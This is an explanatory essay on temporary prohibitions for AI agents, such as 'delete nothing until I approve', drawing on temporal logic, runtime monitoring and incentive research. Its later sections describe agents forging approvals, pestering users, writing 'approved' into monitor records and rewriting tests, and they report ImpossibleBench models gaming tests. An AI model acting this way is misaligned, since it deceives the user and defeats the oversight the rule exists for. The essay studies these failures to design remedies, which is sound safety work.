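The minimum period delays the earliest time the car can go from second 3, when the reading first fell below 20, to second 13. If the car doesn't go then, the reading of 24 at second 14 restarts the wait. The car can next go at second 25 at the earliest, if every reading from second 15 to second 25 stays below 20.

A margin of 2 means that every reading in the period could have been almost 2 points higher without changing the answer. The margin is not the probability of a false "clear", and a margin of 2 gives little assurance if the sensor is often wrong by 5 points.

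Missing data can make the formula true without ten seconds of low readings. If the sensor starts at second 3, there is only one reading to check, and the formula is true if that reading is below 20. The same happens if the sensor fails for nine seconds. The rule should therefore also require a complete set of readings and treat a missing one as a failure. Even a complete set can miss a child who appears and vanishes between two readings.

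### Why "will stay below" can't be checked in time

The car's makers care less about the last ten seconds than about the next ten, when it will be driving past the bus. They might prefer this rule:

G(a → G[0,10] (x < 20))

At second 13, the inner formula covers the readings from seconds 13 to 23, and only the first exists yet. The formula is false because the reading at second 14 is 24, but the car has to decide before that reading arrives. A person reviewing the log later can apply the formula, so it is useful for scoring a run even though it can't serve as a release condition.

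The agent can check a forecast, such as "the highest risk predicted for the next ten seconds is below 20". The software can compare this forecast with the threshold at second 13. But the condition then depends on a prediction, which may be wrong, rather than on what happens on the road. The fault behind Waymo's 2025 recall arose after a change in how its cars predicted the behaviour of others.

A past period of calm is also only evidence that the calm will continue. The agent can keep checking while it acts, if it can stop the action. A car that has begun to move at second 13 can brake at second 14. An email agent can stop a batch of deletions partway through, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

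### Readings that go stale

The action always comes slightly after the check. If the car completes its check at second 13 but takes a second to start moving, it sets off on a reading of 9 when the true figure is 24.

A last check just before moving shortens the delay without removing it. To cover what remains, the software can allow for how fast the danger could grow. If the risk can rise by at most 15 points a second, the latest reading must satisfy:

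x < 20 − 15 × (age of the reading in seconds)

With a delay of one second, the reading must be below 5, so the 9 at second 13 is too high and the car stays still. With a delay of a tenth of a second, any reading below 18.5 is low enough. Faster checking therefore lets the car move more often at the same level of safety. The calculation depends on having the correct maximum rise, which is hard to guarantee when a child may run out from behind a parked van.

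Delays are longer when a person supplies the reading. In Austin, another car passed the bus between the Waymo car's question and the worker's reply. The worker's "No" was wrong rather than out of date, since the stop arms were still out afterwards. But a correct "No" would also have been dangerous if the bus driver had switched the lights on while the worker was typing. The car should treat the answer as applying only to the moment shown in the image the worker saw, and let it expire after a few seconds. It should also check the lights itself before moving, and stay stopped if its own cameras contradict the answer.

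### Thresholds that the agent never meets

Each of these precautions makes the agent wait longer. With a threshold of 10 instead of 20, the car in the example would not have moved in the first 14 seconds. On a busy street where the reading never falls below 12, it would wait forever without breaking the rule.

Long clear periods are especially costly because one bad reading restarts the count. Suppose each reading falls below the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of readings until n in a row are below it is:

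(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ)

At one reading a second, the average waits are:

| Readings below the threshold | Ten-second clear period (n = 11) | Twenty-second clear period (n = 21) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 seconds | 81 seconds |
| 70% | 2 minutes 45 seconds | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 50% | 68 minutes | 49 days |

Traffic comes in busy and quiet spells, so real readings aren't independent, and the wait is usually shorter than the table's figures. But the table shows why an engineer has to choose the threshold and the period together. Doubling the period adds a minute to the wait on the quiet street and makes the rule unusable on the busy one. Before setting either number, the engineer can replay recorded readings from the places where the agent will work and see how often it would have moved.

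A noisy reading near the threshold is also a problem once the car is moving, because a flicker from 19 to 21 would stop it in the middle of the road. Engineers often use two thresholds for this reason. The car might need a reading below 20 to start but stop only if the reading exceeds 30.

Waiting can also do harm, because a stationary car may block a bus or an ambulance. Waymo's features for keeping out of the way address this problem, and the designers of any waiting agent need to plan for waits that go on too long. After two minutes, the car could ask for help or look for a route that doesn't pass the school bus. But the length of the wait is no evidence that the children have finished crossing, so a timeout should never count as r.

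## Judging the condition from incomplete evidence

Like the Waymo car in Austin, an agent often has to judge from incomplete evidence whether r is true. It may have only a message, a camera image or a line in a log. If it judges wrongly, whether it has broken the rule depends on what the rule requires.

### Truth, belief and knowledge

"Delete nothing until I approve" could express three rules. The ban might last until the user approves (the truth rule), until the agent believes she has (the belief rule), or until the agent knows she has (the knowledge rule). With B for "the agent believes" and K for "the agent knows", the formulas are ¬a W r, ¬a W B r and ¬a W K r.

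Knowledge here has the strict meaning used in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016). An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that looks the same to the agent. Unlike a belief, knowledge in this sense can't be false.

The rules give different answers in these cases:

| Situation | Truth rule | Belief rule | Knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has approved, but her message hasn't arrived | May delete | Must wait | Must wait |
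| A forged approval has convinced the agent, and the user hasn't approved | Must wait | May delete | Must wait |
| A forged approval has convinced the agent, and the user's real approval sits unread in another app | May delete | May delete | Must wait |

In the last case the agent is right by luck, because it would have believed the forgery even if the user had never approved.

Suppose the agent deletes emails without the user's approval because of a forgery good enough to fool a careful person. The agent has followed the belief rule and broken the other two. The user's sentence mentions her approval and not the agent's state of mind, so the truth rule is the natural reading. On that reading, a reasonable mistake still breaks the prohibition, though it affects how much anyone should blame the agent. The emails are still gone and the user still hasn't approved, so the agent should stop, tell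 her and repair what it can. Another drawback of the belief rule is that an agent could follow it perfectly by believing every message it reads.

The truth rule already restricts what evidence an agent can act on, although it may seem unfair because an agent can only act on its evidence. Moses proves that if r must be true whenever the agent acts, then the agent must know r whenever it acts. If the agent deletes emails without knowing that the user has approved, then by the definition of knowledge, some other possible situation looks the same to the agent but contains no approval. The agent's choice depends only on what it can see, so it would delete the emails in that situation too, and break the truth rule. An agent that keeps the truth rule in every possible situation must therefore keep the knowledge rule as well.

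Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. The machine loses its connection to the bank and turns away a customer with a large balance. Its specification mentions only the balance, but the machine can't guarantee correct payments unless it can check the balance.

What an agent knows also depends on which situations count as possible. If a perfect forgery counts as possible, the agent never knows that the user has approved, even after receiving her real approval, so it must wait forever. A developer can make forgery much harder, for example by accepting approvals only through a button in the user's own account, or can require less than knowledge.

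An agent can also learn of an event long after it happens. Bollig gives a formula requiring that an observer always eventually learns of an event. For the email agent, it would be G(r → F K P r), where P means "at this step or an earlier one". One of his example systems satisfies such a formula with no upper limit on the delay. In a system like that, an agent that follows the knowledge rule could keep waiting for any length of time after the user approved.

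*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against a requirement close to the knowledge rule. An agent must obtain the evidence for an action before taking it, and a correct action without that evidence counts as a failure. To refund a duplicate charge, for instance, the agent must look up that charge, and finding the same amount on another charge is not enough. Five models, each in two harnesses, were right in 78% to 98% of cases when they judged whether to allow, block or defer a fixed proposal. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out a single action themselves, they succeeded in 31% to 61%. The gap suggests that an agent can be good at judging whether a condition holds and still fail to establish that it does before acting. The gap does not measure how often agents acted too early, because the two tests used different cases and an agent could also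 fail by giving up early or entering the wrong details.

### Monitors that can't ask every question

A monitor faces the same difficulty as the agent. Alechina and colleagues describe an imperfect monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can run on each state. Two states look alike if every test gives the same result for both, and two traces look alike if their states do at every step. The monitor's verdict is "violated" if all the traces that look like the observed one break the rule, "obeyed" if none do, and "undefined" if only some do.

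They illustrate this with the ring road where cars may not exceed 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. A camera identifies each car's position correctly, but the only question it can ask about speed is whether the car is doing more than 70. Cars drive at 60, 70 or 80:

| Speed at position 2 | Above 70? | Over the limit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | No | No | Undefined |
| 70 mph | No | Yes | Undefined |
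| 80 mph | Yes | Yes | Violated |

A driver who keeps to 60 never gets the verdict "obeyed", because a car at 70 would have produced the same answers.

A better camera would solve the problem. If that costs too much, the authorities can replace the ideal rule with one that the camera can check. In this example, the new rule forbids driving above 70 at position 2. Anyone who obeys the ideal rule also obeys the new one, but drivers can now go 70 without a penalty.

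The general method narrows c and a in a prohibition (c, a, r) to the states where the monitor's answers guarantee them, and widens r to every state where the answers leave it possible. Alechina and colleagues prove that every breach of the new rule is also a breach of the original, and that any other checkable rule with this property misses at least as many breaches. The method has two drawbacks. Computing the new rule can take exponential time, and agents may learn which rule is actually enforced. A driver who cares only about fines will then treat the limit as 70.

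A monitor for the email rule might see that the user has replied to the agent's list but be unable to read the reply. Any reply might be an approval, so the widened release condition is "the user has replied". If she replies "no, keep them all" and the agent then deletes everything, it violates her rule but still complies with the widened one.

This kind of approximation suits a monitor that imposes penalties, because it protects the innocent. Software that has to prevent breaches needs the reverse:

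| Part of the rule | To accuse only when certain | To prevent every breach |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (c) | Counts only if certain | Counts if possible |
| Forbidden action (a) | Counts only if certain | Counts if possible |
| Release condition (r) | Counts if possible | Counts only if certain |

With the last column, every breach of the original rule also breaks the new one, so enforcing the new rule also enforces the original. The drawback is needless waiting, which can last forever. The camera can't distinguish 60 from 70, so a barrier that relied on it would have to keep every car out of position 2. Software that couldn't read the user's replies would never let the agent delete anything.

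### When a missing record doesn't mean "no"

Ordinary LTL monitors treat a proposition as false if it doesn't appear in a step. Ferrando and Malvone drop this assumption in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*. They replace each proposition p with two, one for "p is true" and one for "p is false". If a step contains neither, p is unknown.

Their example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and sometimes can't tell a cut from a rust stain. If a real cut goes unreported, an ordinary monitor treats the barrel as undamaged and confirms that the rover was right to move on. Ferrando and Malvone's monitor leaves the question open, which gives the rover a reason to take another picture.

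A gap in the record can also cause a false alarm. *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone) describes a smart home where the coffee machine should start once the residents are up and in the bathroom. The monitor for this rule can detect the residents but not the coffee machine, so an ordinary monitor reports a violation even when the coffee is brewing. The paper's monitor has six possible verdicts instead of three, and here it reports that it will never be able to confirm the rule, not that the rule was violated.

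A missing approval should count differently for a reviewer and for an agent. If the user approved a deletion by phone, the log won't show it, so a reviewer who finds the deletion should treat the approval as unknown and ask her. An agent that is about to delete should wait if it finds no approval in the log.

Records can also be wrong. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study monitors that receive input with steps missing, altered, repeated or swapped with their neighbours. They mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. If w means "the user withdraws the approval", a swap could turn {c} {r} {w} into {c} {w} {r}, and the agent would then act on an approval the user had already withdrawn. Losing the approval would only make the agent wait, and repeating it would do no harm. Numbering the messages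 lets the agent restore their order.

Better evidence usually requires more resources. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) describes a smart home where nobody may open a window until the air conditioner is off. A device that tracks the air conditioner costs 5, one that tracks the window costs 1, and the budget is 5, so the owner can install either but not both. Neither device can detect a breach alone, since a breach consists of an open window and a running air conditioner. Criado's algorithm chooses which devices to install across many rules. Ferrando and Malvone's monitor can also change what it observes during a run. With a budget of 3, the rover's monitor can't identify both cuts (cost 2) and gamma radiation (cost 3) at once, but it can check for radiation in one stretch of the run and for cuts in the next.

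### Fifty chances to be wrong

An agent that waits for approval has to keep checking for it, and under ¬a W r the ban ends at the first "yes". Suppose the agent checks once an hour, the user hasn't approved, and each check has a 2% chance of a false "yes", perhaps because the agent reads "thanks, I'll look tonight" as consent. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "yes" in 50 checks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The agent deletes the emails as soon as it gets a "yes", so the correct checks don't compensate for a false one. To keep the risk over 50 checks below 1%, the chance of a false "yes" on each check would have to be below about 1 in 5,000.

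Requiring two "yes" results in a row greatly reduces the risk if the errors are independent. The probability that two given checks are both wrong is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Fifty checks contain 49 consecutive pairs, so the overall risk is at most 49 × 0.0004, or just under 2%.

But the errors probably aren't independent if the same model reads the same message twice. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated runs, where the paper warns that a confidently wrong agent may agree with itself as reliably as a correct one. The next table keeps the overall rate of false "yes" results at 2% and varies how often one follows another:

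| Chance that a false "yes" is followed by another | At least one in 50 checks | At least two in a row in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 22% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

When errors are correlated, they tend to occur in the same runs, so fewer runs contain any. Correlation also makes the second check nearly useless. In the last row, the agent either misunderstands from the start or never does. A useful second check relies on different evidence. For example, the email agent could ask the user to press a button instead of rereading her message.

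### When acting becomes worthwhile

When approval is unlikely at any given check, a "yes" from a check with a 2% error rate can be wrong much more than 2% of the time. Suppose an agent checks every hour whether the user has approved, the chance of approval between checks is 1%, and the agent never misses a real approval. At each check, the chance of a true "yes" is 1% and the chance of a false one is 0.99 × 2%, or 1.98%, so the first "yes" is false about two times in three. If the errors are independent, an agent that waits for two in a row will be wrong about 4% of the time, and one that waits for three about 0.1%.

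How sure the agent needs to be depends, on the usual approach in decision theory, on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that r is true, E the cost of acting when r is false, and D the cost of waiting when r is already true. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)E, and the expected cost of waiting is pD. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)E < pD, which rearranges to:

p > E / (E + D)

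If deleting the wrong emails would cost the user $500 and waiting another hour needlessly would cost her $5, the threshold is 500/505, or about 99%. Two independent "yes" results leave the agent about 96% sure, which is too low, but three are enough. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) points out that courts also use different thresholds. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil case in the UK requires only a balance of probabilities.

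A user could instead set a target for the agent's whole record, such as having her approval for at least 95% of its deletions. Zamir and Moses prove that, under an independence condition, the agent's average confidence in r when it acts equals the probability that r is true when it acts. But the average can be high even when some decisions are bad. In their example, Alice may fire only if there is at least a 95% chance that Bob fires with her. She sends him two messages, each of which has a 10% chance of being lost, and he fires if he receives either. Bob then reports whether he will fire, but Alice fires whatever he reports. They fire together 99% of the time, which meets the target, yet in 0.9% of cases Alice fires after Bob has told her that he won't. An email agent could likewise meet a 95% target while deleting some emails that it knows the user hasn't approved. To prevent this, the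 threshold has to apply to each deletion separately.

Many people would object that a prohibition isn't meant to be traded off like this. The user wrote "until I approve", but the calculation lets the agent delete whenever that seems worth the risk, so the ban is only as strong as the agent's estimates of E and D. The problem is worst when waiting does harm D whether or not she has approved, as when a full mailbox rejects new messages. Deleting then has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)E < D. If the rejected messages matter more than the emails the agent would delete, this is true even at p = 0, so the ban wouldn't restrain even an agent that is certain she hasn't approved.

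The objection is right that the agent shouldn't weigh the ban against what is lost by waiting, but the agent is still uncertain about r. Without knowledge in Moses's strict sense, it needs some level of evidence at which it stops waiting, and any level short of certainty will allow some breaches. The user can choose that level when she imposes the ban. E and D may help her choose, but the agent shouldn't lower the level later because waiting has become more harmful, just as a judge shouldn't convict on weaker evidence because a trial has overrun. Also, p must be the probability that she has approved, not that she would.

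The objection is stronger for permissions than for facts. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark in which models reassess planned actions as events arrive, separates evidential conditions, where a fact must be sufficiently supported, from authorizational ones, where someone must have granted permission. A driver waiting for a safe gap has to weigh the risk of a collision, because that is part of what "safe" means. An agent waiting for permission doesn't have to weigh risk to tell whether permission was given, and it can usually ask the person who grants it.

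The agent can also ask the user. If a question takes $1 worth of the user's attention and gets a reliable answer, asking has a lower expected cost than deleting straight away unless the agent is more than 99.8% sure, since (1 − p) × $500 must fall below $1 for deleting to be better. Asking also has a lower expected cost than waiting in silence once p exceeds 20%. Under *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back, an agent should seek explicit confirmation before a high-stakes, irreversible action that it can't adequately justify, but refusing too readily also counts as a failure.

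## Agents that bring the condition about themselves

An agent can sometimes make the condition true itself instead of waiting for it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a toy example. A robot scores points for reaching an ice-cream cone. The long route is worth 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The robot scores most by pushing the person into the river and then taking the short route.

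Let c mean "the robot sets off", r mean "nobody is on the path", and a mean "the robot takes the short route". The robot's trace is {c} {r} {a}, so it has obeyed ¬a W r, which prohibits taking the short route until nobody is on the path.

### The argument and its premises

The same reasoning applies to any agent under a temporary prohibition:

1. ¬a W r is true on every trace where r holds at or before the first a.
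2. Its truth doesn't depend on what made r true.
3. The agent can affect whether r becomes true, or how soon.
4. The agent tends to choose actions that let it do a sooner.

So the agent will tend to make r true by whatever means works best, and a monitor for the rule will report no breach.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of weak until. Premise 2 holds because the trace records r without its cause. The conditional prohibitions of Alechina and colleagues likewise end when a given state is reached, whoever brought it about. Their logic can also express the danger, because its formulas can state that an agent has a strategy that reaches a result without sanctions, whatever everyone else does. If the email agent has such a strategy for deleting emails, it doesn't need the user's cooperation. Checking for such a strategy would detect an agent that can forge approvals, but not one that pesters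 the user until she gives in, because pestering isn't guaranteed to work.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the condition. A driverless car can't switch off a school bus's lights, but an email agent can write to the user whose approval it needs.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. In its case study, an LLM agent moved through a grid towards a target, and its moves broadly fitted a rough map that the researchers decoded from its internal activity. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates models' abilities from their results on subtasks, and finds that most models don't fully use those abilities towards the goal they are given. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors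 into bias (consistent pursuit of a wrong goal) and variance (inconsistency between runs). An agent whose errors are mostly variance might cause r improperly on some runs, but it wouldn't steer towards r on all of them.

The argument holds even without a stable goal, as long as training or instructions favour finishing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass the tests. Frontier models of the time often passed anyway by exploiting the tests, and stronger models generally cheated more. A model under the temporary prohibition "Don't release the code until the tests pass" could make its condition r true by rewriting a failing test. Passing the tests was the models' task, so the experiment doesn't show that they were trying to escape a ban, but it makes premise 4 plausible wherever r also counts as success.

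### Where proper causes end

Some ways of causing r are what the person who made the rule had in mind. Others defeat the rule:

| What the agent does | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Runs the distance check that a travel manual requires before a booking | Proper, since the rule exists to get the check done |
| Asks the user once, with a complete list of the emails | Proper, since she can judge the list |
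| Sends one reminder the next day | Usually proper, since she may have missed the question |
| Asks ten times in an afternoon | Improper, since she may agree just to stop the messages |
| Leaves a hotel booking out of its summary of the list | Improper, since she is judging a different list |
| Moves half the mail into new folders first, so that refusing leaves a mess | Improper, since the agent has made refusal costly |
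| Writes "approved" into the record that the monitor reads | Improper, since she has decided nothing |

Forbidding the agent to make r more likely would rule out the first three rows, while forbidding only lying would allow the ten messages and the folders. A better principle is that r must still depend on what the rule's author chose it to test. The user's approval is meant to test whether she wants these emails gone, so a proper request makes approval likely if she would want the listed emails deleted and leaves it unlikely otherwise.

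Repeated asking weakens this dependence even if every message is honest. Suppose that each time the agent asks, the user approves a good list with probability 90% and a bad one, through haste or a slip, with probability 10%. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one approval is:

| Number of requests | Good list | Bad list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 5.2 |
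| 10 | Almost 100% | 65% | 1.5 |

After ten requests, an approval is poor evidence that the list is good.

The folder example needs a further requirement, because once the agent has moved half the mail, approving the rest may really be the user's best choice. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, address a similar loophole, in which an AI system could obey every shutdown request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They therefore require the system to be "cautious", meaning that shutting it down never leaves people worse off in expectation than a neutral baseline. Similarly, refusing permission should leave the user no worse off than before the agent started.

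Carey and Everitt also require the system to obey, and to ensure that the human is "vigilant", meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever her information suggests that stopping is better. They prove that a system with all three properties benefits the human on average. The guarantee covers only the overall balance of benefit and harm, so in their example a system could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

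Contract law uses a broader standard. Under the model rules of UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that works on private law, a party that brings about a condition in bad faith may not rely on its fulfilment. So an agent that got an approval by pestering may not use it, even though r is true. The forged approval above is a different case because it leaves r false.

### Controllers that make the environment misbehave

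The same loophole appears in reactive synthesis, in which a program computes a controller from a specification in temporal logic. The specification usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the controller gives these guarantees". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare such a specification to a coach's promise to win a match if none of the players gets hurt, which the coach can keep by injuring a player.

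They give a formal example too. With q for "the environment makes a request" and g for "the controller grants it", the specification is:

(G F q ∧ G(q → X(¬q W g))) → G(q → X g)

The left side assumes that requests keep coming, and that after each one the environment makes no other until a grant. The right side requires a grant one step after every request. A controller can satisfy the whole formula by never granting anything. After the first request, the environment must either make another request without a grant, which breaks the second assumption, or stop making requests, which breaks the first. Either way, the left side is false, so the implication is true. The temporary prohibition here, ¬q W g, is on the environment, and the controller never issues the grant that would lift it.

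A stricter reading, common in a class of specifications called GR(1), removes this loophole because the controller would violate its guarantee before the environment violated any assumption. The loophole returns if the controller only has to grant each request eventually, because there is no step at which it violates that guarantee.

Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot in a six-cell maze that must keep visiting two corners. The specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two. The tool slugs computed a strategy in which the first robot can move into one of the second robot's corners and stay there forever. The first robot then never visits its own corners again, but the strategy counts as correct because the assumption is now false.

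Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement they call non-conflictingness, which means that after any finite part of a run, the environment must still have some way to meet its assumptions. Their algorithm finds strategies with this property in the same asymptotic time as the usual method. They also show that whether a strategy has the property can't be determined from a single trace, because it depends on what else could have happened.

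Suppose the log of an approval is {c} {r} {a}. The user may have had a choice between "approve" and "refuse", or the agent may have shown her a window with only an "approve" button. The trace is the same in both cases, so no formula over c, a and r can require that she was free to refuse. To check that she was, someone has to inspect the software as well as the log.

Another approach allows only assumptions that the environment can guarantee whatever the controller does. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) gives an algorithm for computing the best ones. Bloem and colleagues consider a requirement of this kind rather strong. It would rule out the assumption that the user answers every question if the agent may send 10,000 questions, because the user couldn't guarantee answering them all.

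Researchers in this field also want controllers to help the environment meet the assumptions made about it, and *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) defines a hierarchy of levels of cooperation. Such help can backfire when the assumption concerns a release condition. If the specification assumes that the user approves, a cooperative controller may press her to approve. The specification should assume only that she answers, whether yes or no.

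### An incentive in a causal diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to spot the problem before anyone builds the agent. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the email agent, it might be:

Request → Approval → Deletion → Reward

"Request" is the agent's choice of how to word its message. Their results cover diagrams with a single decision, so suppose the harness automatically deletes the listed emails once the user approves.

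Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can change its reward by way of that variable. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a deletion that needs approval. A plain question gets approval 60% of the time and a misleading one 90%, so the expected rewards are 6 and 9, and the agent does best by asking the misleading question. We can test for the incentive by assuming that the agent still asks the misleading question but gets approval only 60% of the time, as it would with the plain one. Its expected reward falls from 9 to 6, so it has an incentive to control approval.

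Designers can often see the risk from a causal diagram, without numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. The path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the designer has to know the causal links to draw the diagram. The path also doesn't separate proper from improper influence. An honest question affects the reward through approval too, so cutting the path would remove the agent's reason to ask as well as its reason to mislead.

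### Three remedies

One remedy is to accept r only from a source the agent can't write to. The experiments in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) use two scorers for each task. One is in the agent's workspace, where the agent can read it and, in some settings, edit it. The other runs in an isolated container and recomputes the score from data the agent doesn't have. An approval button in the user's account gives similar protection against forged messages and altered logs. The main objection is that the agent can still influence the person who presses the button.

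*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to train agents well even when they can influence all their feedback. The agent picks two actions independently, carries out one and gets a score for the other. Suppose that honest work deserves 8 points and tampering 2, and that tampering adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, tampering scores 12 and honest work 8, so the agent learns to tamper. With this method, when the agent carries out tampering, the extra 10 points go to whichever action is being scored, so honest work still scores higher, at 18 to 12. In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained this way avoided the tampering that standard agents learned.

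The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every score, and no method can learn under arbitrary tampering. It also protects only the ranking of actions, whereas a prohibition requires a yes-or-no decision about each one. If the user approves anything she rates above 5, adding 10 points to each score gets both actions approved.

A second remedy is to specify which causes of r count. For instance, an approval might lift the ban only if it is given in reply to a message that lists every email, and only if the agent has sent at most two messages about that list. A monitor can check both facts. But nobody can foresee every improper cause. The agent could send two messages about the list and another 20 about how full the mailbox is. Listing the acceptable causes is safer than listing the unacceptable ones, because the ban then stays in force when approval comes about in an unforeseen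 way. A general standard such as good faith covers more cases, but someone has to judge each one.

The third remedy is to make the agent indifferent to whether r occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks. It gains a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband and loses one for each drink it sells to someone without. It also loses a point each time it asks to see ID. A human checks 1% of the customers the robot hasn't checked, and the robot loses a point if the human finds a mistake. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband. Even if a customer looks too young and has a two-thirds chance of being under 18, giving them a wristband earns an expected 0.99 points, while withholding it earns 0.

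Armstrong and O'Rourke make the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Only the customer's age affects that, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. The email agent's reward could similarly depend on whether the user would have approved if asked one plain question. This reward would be used for training, and the agent would still need her actual approval before deleting anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this version is no use where people want the real event to control the agent. For those cases, they offer a version in which the drinks reward counts only customers whose ID a human has checked.

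Farquhar and colleagues' remedy for the ice-cream robot is similar. They score each action as if the person stayed on the path whatever the robot did. The robot then gains nothing by barging into the person, so it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short one. The method removes the incentive to cause r, but the robot can still cause r by accident. In their simulation of a system that recommends articles, for example, even random recommendations changed what users liked.

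The main objection to indifference is that it removes good motives along with bad ones. Carey and Everitt note that the improved version, causal indifference, still gives an agent no incentive to inform the human properly. An email agent that gains nothing from approval has no reason to explain its list, or even to ask about it.

### Agents that never ask

An agent that never asks for approval also satisfies ¬a W r, but its task can get stuck. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the instructions for the simulated user describe it as busy and not monitoring the agent. The user replies only when the agent writes, so r can't come true until the agent asks.

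A separate duty to ask solves this. With q now standing for "the agent asks for approval", the obvious formula is G(c → F q), but an agent can put off asking for ever without breaking it at any definite step. A time limit makes the breach visible:

G(c → F[0,60] q)

The agent must now ask within 60 minutes of the instruction. This requirement is fair to the agent, unlike a requirement that approval arrive, because the agent controls whether it asks. The rule can also cap the number of requests so that the agent doesn't ask too often.

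The rule should also cover what happens if the user never answers. Under UNIDROIT's rules, when a contract needs public permission, the responsible party must apply for it without undue delay and, where appropriate, tell the other party the result. If the authority neither grants nor refuses permission within a reasonable time, either party may end the contract, but the delay doesn't remove the need for permission. An email agent could likewise stop after two days without an answer and report that it has deleted nothing.

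Under the rule "If I don't answer within a day, go ahead", the prohibition ends if the user doesn't reply. The agent therefore gains if she doesn't see its question, for example because it asked on the first day of her holiday. A user who wants such a rule for unimportant emails would do better to count the day from when she opens the question.

The harness can also send the question itself, with fixed wording and a list it compiles from the agent's proposed deletions. The agent then needs no incentive to ask and can't slant the question, but it can still make approval more likely by proposing emails the user is happy to lose.

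## Blocking the action until the condition holds

The harness carries out every tool call, so it can refuse a call that comes before the condition is met. In this approach, called runtime enforcement, software outside the model checks each proposed action and runs only those that follow the rule. If an agent wrongly concludes that it has approval to delete an email, it can still make the call, but the harness will block the deletion.

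### The enforcement loop

Under "delete nothing until I approve", each proposed call goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as deleting message 17.
2. The software translates the call, and anything that has happened since the last one, into propositions. A deletion becomes a, and a message from the user becomes r if it gives approval.
3. The software works out which state the monitor would enter if the call went ahead.
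4. If that state is "violated", the software refuses the call and tells the agent. Otherwise it runs the call, adds it to the trace and moves the monitor on.

With the three-state monitor for ¬a W r, a run might go like this:

| Event | Propositions | Monitor's next state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to read the inbox | { } | Waiting | The call runs |
| The agent asks to delete message 17 | {a} | Violated | The software refuses, and the monitor stays in "waiting" |
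| The user approves | {r} | Released | Nothing to run |
| The agent asks to delete message 17 | {a} | Released | The call runs |

The software has to leave a refused deletion out of the trace. "Violated" is a final state, so recording the attempt as a deletion would mark the rule as permanently broken even though the user had lost nothing.

The software must also determine whether a is true before the call runs. It can identify a call to the delete tool by name, but a call that runs a script called "cleanup" might delete 1,000 emails or none. Anand and colleagues therefore separate propositions that depend only on the proposed call and the history from those that depend on the call's result. If the software can detect a deletion only from the call's result, it can report the breach but can't prevent it.

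### Masks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, often choosing from a short list of actions. Software can then remove forbidden actions from the list before the agent chooses. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), give each action a formula about the past and offer the action only while its formula is true. For deleting emails, the formula would be P r, "the user has approved", on a trace that starts at the trigger. The software evaluates each formula from the current facts and the truth values that the formula's parts had one step earlier, so the work at each step doesn't grow with the length of the run.

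One of their experiments uses a prohibition that keeps coming back. A simulated boat is meant to sail clockwise round a track with four checkpoints, and it earns a reward for reaching a checkpoint from the right direction. An ordinary agent learned to shuttle back and forth over a single checkpoint. The mask forbids the boat to move west once it has passed the north or west checkpoint, until it reaches the south or east one:

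G(move west → (¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east)))

This formula is the same as the one for a permission that the user can withdraw, except for the letters used. The agent learned to sail proper laps when it was also given similar formulas for the other three directions.

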